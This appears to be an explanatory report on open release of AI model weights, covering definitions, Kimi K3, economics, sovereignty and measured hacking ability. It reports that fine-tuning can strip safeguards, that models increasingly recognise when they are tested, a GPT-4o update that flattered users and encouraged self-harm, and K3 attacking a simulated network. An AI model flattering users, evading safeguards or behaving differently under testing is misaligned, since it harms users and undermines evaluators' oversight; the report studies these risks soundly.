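# Open Release of Powerful AI Models: Who Should Decide, Under Which Rules, and Who Pays for Upkeep

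## What does it mean to publish an AI model openly?

An AI model is a computer program whose abilities come almost entirely from a very large set of numbers called weights. Open release means putting those weights on the internet for anyone to download. Some companies, including Moonshot AI and DeepSeek in China, do this with their best models. OpenAI and Google publish the weights of some less capable models but keep their best models on private servers, where customers pay to use them. Once a model's weights are published, nobody can recall them. People have argued since 2019 about whether some models are too dangerous to publish, and since July 2026 the question has also been pressing in Washington.

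### Weights, and what a downloader can do with them

A model's weights are numbers set during training. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* explains that an algorithm takes the model through vast amounts of text and other data, adjusting billions or trillions of these numbers until the model can predict text and eventually write it. Nobody chooses the individual numbers or can read them as a programmer reads source code, but they hold most of what the model has learned. A person with the weights and some freely available software has the model itself, whereas a ChatGPT customer has only a connection to it.

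Anyone who downloads the model can run it on private hardware, without being monitored or sending data elsewhere. Researchers can inspect it by recording the numbers inside it as it runs and looking for patterns. Someone with the right skills can also fine-tune it, which means training it a little further, usually on little data, to change how it behaves. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review by over 100 experts, mentions fine-tuning for minority languages and for medical note-taking. Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards, the measures that stop a model from helping with harm, such as its trained refusals. The downloader can then copy the modified model and share it.

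How many people can do all this depends on the model's size. Moonshot's Kimi K3, the model behind the present dispute, has 2.8 trillion weights and is a 1.56-terabyte download, according to the programmer and blogger Willison (2026). According to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), the launch note of an open-source program for running models, K3 can "barely fit" on a single server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips, or needs at least sixteen B200 chips. Because this is data-centre equipment, most people who want K3 will rent it from a host, a company that stores a model for download or runs it for others. On release day, the marketplace OpenRouter already listed seven such companies, most of them charging the same price as Moonshot.

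Other open models are far smaller. In mid-2025, some of the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing such models, were about 400 times the size of others (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025, *Beyond the Binary*). A rule written for "open models" in general would apply to all of them.

### The steps from closed to open

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of release, from fully closed to fully open, though later authors have divided the range differently. Near the closed end, the developer keeps the weights on its own servers, and people use the model through an app or connect their own programs to it. Claude and the image generator Midjourney work this way. A somewhat more open approach is to give the weights to vetted researchers, as Meta did with its first LLaMA model in 2023.

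The next form of release is publication under a restrictive licence. Moonshot AI's K3 licence lets anyone use, copy, change, fine-tune and sell the model. But a business that sells access to models for others to build on needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million in a year. Any product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the name "Kimi K3". These terms protect Moonshot's business, and the licence's only term on harmful use is a line about complying with the law.

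A free licence has no such conditions. The standard ones, such as MIT and Apache, come from software, and Moonshot's earlier model K2 used the MIT licence with one added paragraph about displaying the name. In the most open releases, the developer publishes the training code and data along with the weights, so that others can study how the model was made and try to rebuild it.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) identifies the public release of the weights as the point on this scale that matters by far the most for control over a model. Once the weights are public, the developer can no longer update its filters, cut off access, watch for abuse or shut the system down. Licences do little to restore that control. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's models served Chinese military purposes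 anyway.

### What counts as open-source AI

Newspapers and politicians often call any downloadable model "open source". In software, the term's settled meaning is that the author publishes the source code under a licence that lets anyone use, study, change and share it. The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit organisation, maintains this definition, and in 2024 it issued one for AI with the same four freedoms. Users must be able to exercise them "for any purpose and without having to ask for permission".

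A model's weights are of limited use to someone who wants to know how it was made, so they can't take the place of source code on their own. To publish a model openly, a developer must release the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to "build a substantially equivalent system". If the developer cannot lawfully share some of the data, such as medical records, a detailed description of it is enough.

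Some people in the field wanted a stricter rule requiring all training data to be public, because outsiders cannot fully reproduce or check a model without it. The Open Source Initiative replied in its FAQ, *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, that such a rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche and exclude it from fields like medicine. That seems right in practice, though it means a model can be called open source even when outsiders must take the developer's word for part of its history.

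Even with this concession, few well-known models qualify. When volunteers tested the definition, Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed, most of them from non-profit or research groups. Meta's Llama 2, Microsoft's Phi-2, Mistral's Mixtral and xAI's Grok failed because they lacked required components, had unsuitable licences, or both. The organisation treats these results as a trial of the definition and does not certify models. K3 would fail on its licence alone, since large hosts have to ask permission. Moonshot does not claim that K3 meets the definition and consistently calls it "open weight", for which Willison gives the company credit.

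The more common practice is to release a model's weights without disclosing its training data. In 2022, over 79% of downloads from Hugging Face were of models with disclosed training data; by 2025 the share was 39%, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025). In Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026), Stanford computer scientist James Landay called this practice "open distribution", in which people can run the model but cannot see what went into it or why it behaves as it does.

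The definition deliberately leaves safety for a separate discussion. A dangerous model can meet all its conditions, and a model with secret training data can be harmless. For misuse, the first question is whether the weights are public, because people need the weights to run the model and change it.

### What a developer can still do after launch

The practical difference between a closed and an open launch shows up when something goes wrong.

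| Task after launch | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Filter requests and answers | The developer runs filters on its own servers and can tighten them | The developer can supply filters, but users can switch them off |
| Monitor use | The developer can look for patterns of abuse | The developer sees nothing of copies that run elsewhere |
| Ban a user | The developer closes the account | A downloader has no account to close |
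| Patch a flaw | The developer updates the model for everyone at once | The developer can publish a new version, and users may keep the old one |
| Withdraw the model | The developer switches it off | The developer can delete its own upload and ask hosts to do the same |

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two releases by the same company. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous one. A few months later it published the weights of another model, gpt-oss-120b, which people have since downloaded from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. If that model had shown the same fault, OpenAI could have done little more than publish a corrected version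 and ask people to use it.

Governments can't withdraw an openly released model either. In 2026 the US Commerce Department used an export-control order to force Anthropic to take two of its closed models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, fully offline. No such order could remove the copies of K3 on servers around the world. People who depend on a model therefore have a reason to prefer an open one, which neither its maker nor a foreign government can take away.

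Hosts can remove an open model from their platforms, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts as a significant barrier to casual misusers, though a determined person will find a copy elsewhere. Closed developers, meanwhile, do not always use the powers they have. *Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer and colleagues, 2024), a joint statement by experts from companies, universities and civil society, observed that closed developers' monitoring and enforcement were still immature and uneven, which made it hard to tell how often closed models had a real advantage. Practices may have changed since then, but a closed model that nobody monitors is not much safer than an open one.

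A developer can publish a closed model later, but it cannot withdraw a model it has already published, however diligent anyone is. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that the developer also cannot trace particular cases of misuse back to their source. The developer may therefore never learn that publishing the model was a mistake. This is why so much of the debate is about checks before release.

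### From GPT-2 to Kimi K3

The argument over open release began in early 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator that is very small by today's standards. OpenAI withheld the full version because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology" (ADTmag, *OpenAI Releases Update of GPT-2 Unsupervised Language Model*, 2019). It first published a version with 124 million weights, then released larger ones over the following months, using the intervals to study risks and benefits, according to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). In August, after publishing a version with 774 million weights, OpenAI still reserved the right to stop if a partner's findings or malicious use gave it cause. It published the full model, with 1.5 billion weights, on 5 November 2019. By then OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse", and it conceded that motivated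 people could build such a model without its help.

In February 2023, Meta tried a different kind of caution, giving the weights of LLaMA only to researchers it approved case by case. Within weeks somebody had posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and copies spread over file-sharing networks, as CyberScoop reported at the time. One leak was enough to defeat the vetting. Meta published later Llama models itself, under its own licence, and did much to make open release popular.

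In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek openly released R1, which matched OpenAI's o1, a leading closed model, on a number of tests. Open release was no longer mainly for weaker models. That August, OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open-weight release since GPT-2.

On 17 July 2026, Moonshot presented Kimi K3 as a model close to the best American ones. Three days later it had to stop taking new subscribers because it had run out of computing capacity, and on 27 July it released the weights for free. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, thought this made good business sense. US export controls leave Chinese companies short of chips, and a company that publishes its weights can spread its model on hardware that others have paid for. Dean W. Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, warned that a world dominated by open-weight models could end in "full AI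 communism". By early August, the US government was considering whether to extend its scrutiny of new American models to Chinese open ones, and Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than twenty other companies had signed an open letter against hasty restrictions.

Moonshot has already replaced K3 as the leading open-weight model with its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which ranked first among open-weight models on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis on 3 December 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates that a closed model had reached the same level about three months earlier. The strongest American open-weight model was Amazon's Ergo, whose weights had been public for two days. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) lists two other Chinese companies, Xiaomi and DeepSeek, among the developers Moonshot had overtaken.

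Models like these need maintenance after release, but their publishers are not obliged to provide it. Moonshot supplies K3 "as is", without warranty. Much of the software that runs it is open source, and outsiders helped make it work well. Moonshot published some code for one new component of K3, and the vLLM team adapted it. Shikhar Mishra, an independent programmer, made it faster, and within a day the team had tested his version and begun integrating it. People who fix and update a project and review changes to it are called its maintainers, and a great many companies rely on such work without paying for it.

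Bateman and colleagues found in 2024 that a fairly small number of for-profit companies had made most decisions about whether to publish highly capable models, largely in private. This raises three questions. Should a powerful model's developer decide whether it may be published, or should institutions that answer to the public? Which rules should apply, and should they be the same as for closed commercial models? And who pays for the upkeep of the open models and software that so many others depend on?

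## What does society gain from open release?

*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a three-page letter to US policymakers dated 24 July, is the fullest statement of industry's case for open release. Microsoft coordinated the letter, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). The number of signatories grew from 25 companies and groups at launch to more than 270 by early August. The signatories argue that open models make AI cheaper and its market more competitive, give customers control over their own data and systems, and keep power from concentrating in a few companies. They also expect openness to make AI safer, since many people can examine a public model. They want the US government to avoid "premature restrictions on open models", widen access to computing power, and invest in shared datasets and testing tools.

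Many signatories would profit if Washington agreed. Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs the models, Microsoft and Amazon rent out servers, and many smaller firms build products on models that others trained. None of the first 25 sold access to a closed frontier model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which did not sign at first, had the most to gain from a crackdown, as The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* pointed out. OpenAI and Google later signed, but Anthropic was still not on the August list. The signatories may still be right, but their number is weak evidence of that because so many have a commercial interest.

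### Prices and competition

The developer of a closed model controls who may sell it and at what price. Once the weights are public, any company with the hardware can offer the model, and competition should push the price towards the cost of renting the chips. In January 2025 DeepSeek charged $2.19 for a million tokens of output from its open model R1 (a token is roughly a word), while OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview, according to the Bank of Italy economist Taboga (2026) in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*.

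Taboga compared Kimi K3's price with those of its rivals, and also compared the cost of running each model on the Intelligence Index, a set of tests from Artificial Analysis.

| Model | Weights | Price per million output tokens | Cost of the full set of tests | Output tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Open | $15.00 | $2,437 | 33 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | $4.40 | $712 | 177 |
| Grok 4.5 | Closed | $6.00 | $640 | 52 |
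| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | $30.00 | $3,443 | 69 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | $25.00 | $3,753 | 58 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | $50.00 | $5,631 | 73 |

K3's output price was half that of GPT-5.6 Sol, but K3 used about twice as many tokens as a typical model on these tests, and the saving shrank to 29%. Grok 4.5, a closed and slightly weaker model, was far cheaper than K3. Competition between hosts also did little to lower K3's price at first, perhaps because large hosts need Moonshot's agreement.

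The economists Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue estimated that the whole market would save about $25 billion a year by moving work to open models wherever they were the better buy. According to MIT Sloan, they found that open models reached about 90% of closed models' performance at release and cost 87% less to run, yet handled only 20% of the tokens on OpenRouter. The $25 billion figure is probably too high, because customers also pay for reliability and for not having to rebuild their systems, and because test scores can overstate how well open models perform. *How far behind are open models?* put their lag at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't train on.

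Nagle and Yue's data ended in September 2025, and customers have since moved a lot of work to open models. Taboga estimates that the share of OpenRouter's tokens handled by closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 62% in January 2026 to 23% in July. Vercel runs a service that connects applications to many models, and its *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) reports that open models' share of the service's tokens rose from 11% in April to 29% in June. That share had reached 62% by 22 August, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026).

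These services make it easy to switch models, so their customers probably watch prices more closely than most. Among US enterprises, three providers still handled about 88% of production use through paid developer APIs, according to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026). An employee of Reflection, an AI company that signed the letter, wrote that article. Executives interviewed for *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (Kulp, 2026) were mostly still experimenting with open-weight models.

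In June, open models accounted for 29% of tokens on Vercel's service but under 4% of spending. Customers mostly gave them cheap, high-volume work and kept paying for closed models on harder tasks. The small share of spending understates the benefit, because customers keep the money they save. Openness's contribution to the general fall in prices is less clear. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the drop at about sixtyfold in 45 months for models of GPT-4's level, and cheaper hardware explains part of it. Prices also may not keep falling, as DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6 in August.

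### Who will pay for the next frontier model?

Low prices may discourage investment in new models. In his July post warning of "full AI communism", which onusoz (2026) reposted in full, Dean Ball of OpenAI called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because they "deter further AI capex", meaning spending on things like data centres and chips. Ball had described the underlying economics in June, in a passage that Willison quotes. A company spends heavily to train a frontier model and has only a few months to earn the money back before competitors catch up and profits shrink. A free model of nearly the same quality reduces what the company can earn in those months, and investors who expect this will put up less money for the next model. Ball expects the state would eventually have to provide AI instead.

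Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has built open models himself, accepted Ball's economic argument but drew the opposite conclusion. He wrote in Interconnects' *Kimi K3* that lower profits would slow the development of the most advanced models, which would give people more time to deal with new capabilities and leave less power with a few developers. Whether Ball's argument counts against openness therefore depends partly on how fast one wants the most advanced models to improve.

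Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, disputed the economics. Linux is free and does much of what Windows does, yet companies built Android and much of the cloud business on it, so the profits moved to other products. Stout added that if customers still pay for frontier models, free substitutes pose little threat, and if they stop, the extra quality wasn't worth its price. This second argument overlooks that a customer who switches to a free copy of an older model may still want somebody to train the next one, and would lose out if nobody could afford to. The comparison with Linux is also imperfect because, as Taboga notes, companies make today's open models in expensive training runs and release them for strategic reasons.

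So far, a strong open release has not stopped investment. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion to $82 billion in the year to April 2026, after R1 had supposedly shown that AI needed fewer chips. Use of the four big US developers' closed models on OpenRouter grew nearly fortyfold between January 2025 and July 2026. These figures don't rule out that investment might have grown faster without open competition. Closed developers still have profitable months before an open model matches theirs. By Raschka's measure, K3 reached the public 95 days after a closed model of the same level, and K3.1 Pro 64 days after. If that interval keeps shrinking, Ball's objection will get stronger.

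### Control over data and systems

A hospital or bank can keep its records in-house by running an open model on its own machines. Fitz Nowlan, an executive at the software firm SmartBear, told Kulp that open models also appeal because a customer of a big AI developer risks having that developer launch a competing product.

Some users could not rent the models they need at any price. Mozilla, which signed the letter, describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, under a licence that leaves the recordings with the communities that gave them. Farmers in East Africa use a model on their phones to diagnose diseased cassava leaves where there is no signal. These examples show the value of openness in general, but because the models are small, they are little evidence on whether anyone should publish the weights of a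 frontier model.

Controlling a model also takes work. In a survey by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, 79% of developers used open models and 71% used closed ones, but open models reached production 12 percentage points less often. The developers most often named the cost of computing, security and compliance, and continuing maintenance as obstacles; only 17% said the models weren't good enough. An organisation can avoid much of this work by renting an open model from a host. Its data then goes to the host, but it can still move to another host and keep using the same model.

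### Research, and the "many eyes" argument

Researchers who have a model's weights can study it without the developer's permission and repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same version. Companies produce over 90% of notable AI models, and developers disclose least about the most capable ones, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) complains that universities can hardly get access to the best systems, even though those systems grew out of university research.

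Some research needs less access than this. In a 2024 experiment, Qi and colleagues found that ten harmful training examples were enough to undo a model's safeguards. They tested Llama 2, whose weights were public, and the closed GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's paid service for less than $0.20. OpenAI could have refused the experiment or closed the service, but nobody could have stopped the work on Llama 2.

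Technical ideas can also spread without the release of weights. In *Kimi K3*, Lambert traces the development of a more efficient way for models to handle long texts. Academic researchers did much to develop it, a version called Gated DeltaNet appeared in late 2024, and by mid-2026 K3 and Alibaba's Qwen models used related designs. Moonshot described its own version in a paper before building K3 on it. This history is a good argument for publishing research, which a company can do while keeping its weights private. For research on the models themselves, Asawa and Gonzalez suggest in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power* that public-interest institutions could give trusted researchers secure access to the weights, under rules that the developers do not control. This would meet many research needs without a public release, but only for people the institutions approve.

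The signatories of the letter go further and argue that inspection makes open models safer, as it did with open-source software. Programmers call this the "many eyes" argument, meaning that the more people read a program, the sooner somebody notices a mistake. A reviewer can find the faulty line of code, see why it fails and propose a fix. Once the maintainers accept it, everyone who updates the program gets it.

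Nobody can find a fault by reading a model's weights the way a programmer reads code. Outsiders can instead give the model thousands of inputs and study its answers, or look for patterns in its internal activity. These methods can reveal a fault but can't show that no others remain, and testers may never find a behaviour that appears only after one rare phrase. Outsiders usually can't check what the model was trained on either. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the training data information required by the Open Source Initiative's definition.

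Models are also harder to repair than software, so the comparison between them works fairly well for finding problems but poorly for fixing them. Somebody has to fine-tune the model, check that the new training hasn't damaged anything else and persuade people to download the result. Casper and colleagues observe that private companies have limited incentives to develop robust safeguards for frontier open-weight models.

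Finding problems is still valuable. Outside experts test closed models too, but Asawa and Gonzalez point out that the developer decides who gets access, what they may examine and how much of the outcome becomes public. The developer of an open model can't control outside testing in this way. Attackers can also study the weights for weaknesses to exploit, and whether defenders gain more than attackers is a question about the dangers of open release.

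### Self-reliance, especially in poorer countries

Very few countries can train a frontier model. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026), by an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, cites a 2024 count by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, which found that only 39 countries hosted public cloud regions and 30 of them offered the chips that AI needs. Most other countries must either run a modest model on ordinary servers or send their data to a foreign company. Open weights improve the first option, because somebody else has already paid for the training and local engineers can adapt the model to local needs. Adaptation matters because models tend to contain less information about poorer countries, which appear less in their training data.

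Gomes argues that restricting open models could paradoxically make the world less safe. If people lose lawful access and get nothing in return, Gomes expects them to turn to unsupervised copies, foreign cloud services and suppliers outside Western rules. The evidence is indirect, because it shows people getting around other restrictions, not restrictions on model weights. Smugglers moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips in 2024 and 2025, and 69% of organisations in a Gartner survey suspected or had evidence that staff were using forbidden AI tools. Gomes also concedes that the same weights that give a country independence let anyone remove a model's safeguards, and proposes controls built into chips to address this.

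The argument is strongest for smaller models. A country without data-centre chips can't run K3 domestically, whatever the licence allows, and Gomes is thinking of versions that fit on conventional servers. A government could therefore accept the whole argument about poorer countries and still want a say over the release of the largest models.

Donated access to a closed model is one alternative to open release, with its own drawbacks. In May 2026 Anthropic and the Gates Foundation announced a $200 million partnership for health, education and economic mobility, mainly in poorer countries, that includes free use of Anthropic's models. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) welcomes the services this will fund, but warns that a generation of public projects will depend on one company's model and face an uncertain future when the subsidy ends.

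Free weights can create dependence too. In 2025, Malaysia announced a "sovereign" AI system that ran DeepSeek's model on Huawei's chips, then withdrew the announcement within a day under US pressure (Sharma, 2026, *Open-Weight Diplomacy*). Sharma argues that a country can keep a downloaded model forever but will want the next version, and the Chinese government is reportedly considering export controls on its companies' most advanced weights. Some developers in Southeast Asia protect themselves by building on both American and Chinese models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) recommends that governments store lawfully obtained weights and maintain the capacity to run them, in case a supplier or another state cuts off access. The stored models would remain usable as a fallback but would become outdated.

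### Does openness spread power?

The letter warns that a few closed models would leave critical technology in the hands of a few providers, each a single point of failure. A developer that publishes a model can no longer cut off its customers or force updates on them.

But the developer still decides what the next model will be like and whether to publish it. Training remains expensive. Taboga cites an estimate that the computing for Meta's open Llama 3.1 cost $170 million. The US has roughly three quarters of the world's AI supercomputing performance and China about 15%, according to figures in Gomes. Few developers make open models. Mozilla found that eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter in August 2026 had open weights, and that Chinese companies had built seven of those eight.

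Some of the power the developer gives up goes to other large companies. Most people who use a model like K3 depend on cloud firms and on Nvidia, both well represented among the letter's signatories. In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, Mozilla's technology chief, Krikorian (2026), thinks that what matters most now is the software around the model, which determines what the model can access, remember and do, and which the big developers are trying to keep closed.

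Share prices after K3's announcement suggest that a strong open model hurts small specialized companies more than large diversified ones. Taboga found that Zhipu and MiniMax, two Chinese companies that mainly sell models, lost 35% and 17% of their value in two days. Alibaba and Tencent, which also make models but have large cloud and consumer businesses, lost about 1% each. Other news was moving markets that week, so this evidence is only suggestive.

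Two 2023 papers by Elizabeth Seger, a researcher on AI governance, and her colleagues helped to clarify this debate. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* counts decentralised control among the advantages of open release, but argues that the risks may be too great for some future models and that society should look for other ways to get the same benefits. *Democratising AI* distinguishes between letting more people use AI, letting more people develop it, sharing its profits and giving people a say in how it is governed. Open weights mainly help people use and adapt AI, and they give outsiders no vote on which models a company trains or releases.

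The argument that open release spreads power still has some merit. A public model limits how badly any one provider can treat its customers, because they can switch to it, and the limit is tighter the closer the public model is to the frontier. But Asawa and Gonzalez point out that weak open models avoid the safety problem without spreading power, while a model strong enough to challenge the leading companies would also give everyone access to its most dangerous abilities.

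## How much danger does open release add?

Someone who uses an open model to break into a computer might have managed with a search engine, an ordinary hacking tool or an older model. Researchers therefore try to estimate marginal risk, the harm an open release adds beyond what people could already do without it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed a six-step method for this, applied it to the research of the time, and found that most studies could not show whether open models made things worse. As of 2026, both the tests and the models are much better.

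### The six steps

An analyst first describes the threat precisely, including who the attackers are, since a lone hacker and a government have very different resources. The analyst then estimates how much of this harm already happens without open models and how well existing defences, such as spam filters and criminal law, limit it. It makes sense to look for evidence of what open models add only after these steps. Next, the analyst asks how easily defenders could adapt, perhaps by using the same models. Finally, the analyst writes down the assumptions behind the estimate and how uncertain it is.

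How much danger open release adds depends heavily on the baseline. A model that answers questions about viruses may add little compared with an internet search. An analyst can also compare open release with selling the same model as a closed service, but then has to check how well that service's safeguards work in practice.

In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little to the risk of attackers finding security flaws automatically. Attackers had used automated tools for years, defenders could use the new models too, and the researchers knew of no malicious user who had succeeded with an open one. But they judged that open models substantially increased the risk of fake sexual images of real people. Photoshop had long made such images possible, but open image models let people without any skill produce them. Users could fine-tune a model to depict a particular person,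 many of these models ran on a phone, and there were already victims.

The researchers also examined seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found the analysis incomplete in six. Those six may still have been right about the danger, but they hadn't compared it with what attackers and defenders could already do.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't weigh the added risk against the benefits of release and can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of. They also spell out the assumptions behind the reassuring verdict on security flaws: defenders would still have better access to the best tools, they would invest in using them, and better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. The dispute now centres on whether these assumptions still hold.

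### How small additions accumulate

As an invented example, suppose 1,000 people want to carry out a certain attack in a given year. If 0.1% of them would succeed without open models and 0.3% would succeed with a new open model, the release adds two expected successful attacks, raising the total from one to three.

Now suppose an earlier open model already lets 0.25% succeed. The baseline is then 2.5 successes, and the new release adds only 0.5, although the model is as capable as before.

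0.5 is the right number for a decision about that one release, because withholding the new model would not remove the old one from anyone's computer. But the same calculation causes problems when a regulator applies it to every release in turn.

| Stage | Expected successes | Added since the previous stage | Added since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| No open model | 1.0 | – | – |
| First release | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
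| Second release | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Third release | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Fourth release | 3.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |

A regulator who blocks any release that adds more than one successful attack would approve all four, and successful attacks would triple. Measuring every release against the original baseline would prevent this, because the regulator would block the third release. Its developer could fairly complain that two thirds of the added risk came from models other companies had already published.

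If another developer publishes an equally capable model six months later, blocking the fourth release prevents only half a year's worth of successes, or 0.25. A country that acts alone can therefore at best delay the added danger, and the value of that delay depends on what defenders do with it.

The estimate can also go out of date. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* warns that a comparison on release day doesn't determine how much harm will follow, because people may later fine-tune the model in ways that weaken its protections. It proposes predefined triggers for re-evaluating a model. It also notes that testing before release has become harder because frontier models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

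### How far open models trail at hacking

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models, published its first public comparison of open and closed models' hacking ability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the leading open models performed like closed ones released four to seven months earlier. The institute had measured a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

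One part of the comparison used 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. The easiest suited a technical person with little security experience, and the hardest usually required at least ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was five months behind.

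The other part tested whether a model could carry out a long attack by itself. The model had to complete a 32-step attack on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was also seven months older and had not been at the frontier even when it was released.

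UK AISI gives the network result less weight because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) ran its own tests and also rated GLM-5.2 equal to Opus 4.6 at hacking.

Open models were much cheaper to run. At advertised prices, a full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. Lower prices let an attacker try more times. About 70 attempts with V4-Pro cost the same as one with Opus, but more attempts don't help with a step the model can't do.

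Other measurements found a similar gap. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, with the leading closed models, using an index of hacking ability from the research group Epoch AI. Raschka measured the gap in general ability by taking the leading open models' scores on 3 December 2026 and looking up when a publicly available closed model had first reached them.

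| Type of ability | Open model | Time behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Short hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| Simulated network attack | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI's hacking index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| General ability | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |

Raschka's figures can't be used to measure danger, since a model may be better at office work than at hacking. They also show no steady trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, and Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind in December 2026. The closed developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, which would make the true gap longer.

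A lag of a few months can make a considerable difference to what a model can do. Mozilla estimated that open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months in the length of task they can complete. That length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models. At that pace, a 4.4-month gap means the best closed models can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as the best open ones can.

None of these gaps measures marginal risk, though people often treat them as if they did. An open model can add danger even if a closed model could already do the same things, because a criminal may have no usable access to the closed model, whose developer refuses dangerous requests and closes accounts. For that person, the baseline is the best earlier open model, plus whatever help they can still trick a closed service into giving. An open model that trails the frontier by half a year can still be the strongest hacking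 tool that many people have ever had.

### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had recorded. When the institute published its comparison in July, it could not tell whether open models would soon make the same jump.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 fell short of the best closed models at exploiting software flaws. The British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested it together days before Moonshot published the weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports results on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write a program to exploit each of 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2. But it never managed to run the attacker's own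 code on the target, the most serious result, which the best closed models achieved for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attack on the simulated network. It completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models finished it in six and seven out of ten. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone gave it a way in and told it to attack.

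Real networks may be harder to attack, because the simulated one had no staff defending it, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route its designers had built in for the attacker. The institutes also switched off the American models' safeguards to compare raw ability, so the results do not show how much the versions available to the public could help a criminal. The six extra steps over GLM-5.2 are the best available indication of K3's marginal risk, meaning how much it added to the hacking ability of open models.

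GLM-5.3 came much closer to the frontier. Z.ai announced it in August and gave selected partners early access, but held back the weights for about two weeks of safety checks before publishing them under the MIT licence. In a Reuters report by Baptista and Chen, Gabriel Wagner of the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI said he believed no Chinese developer had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

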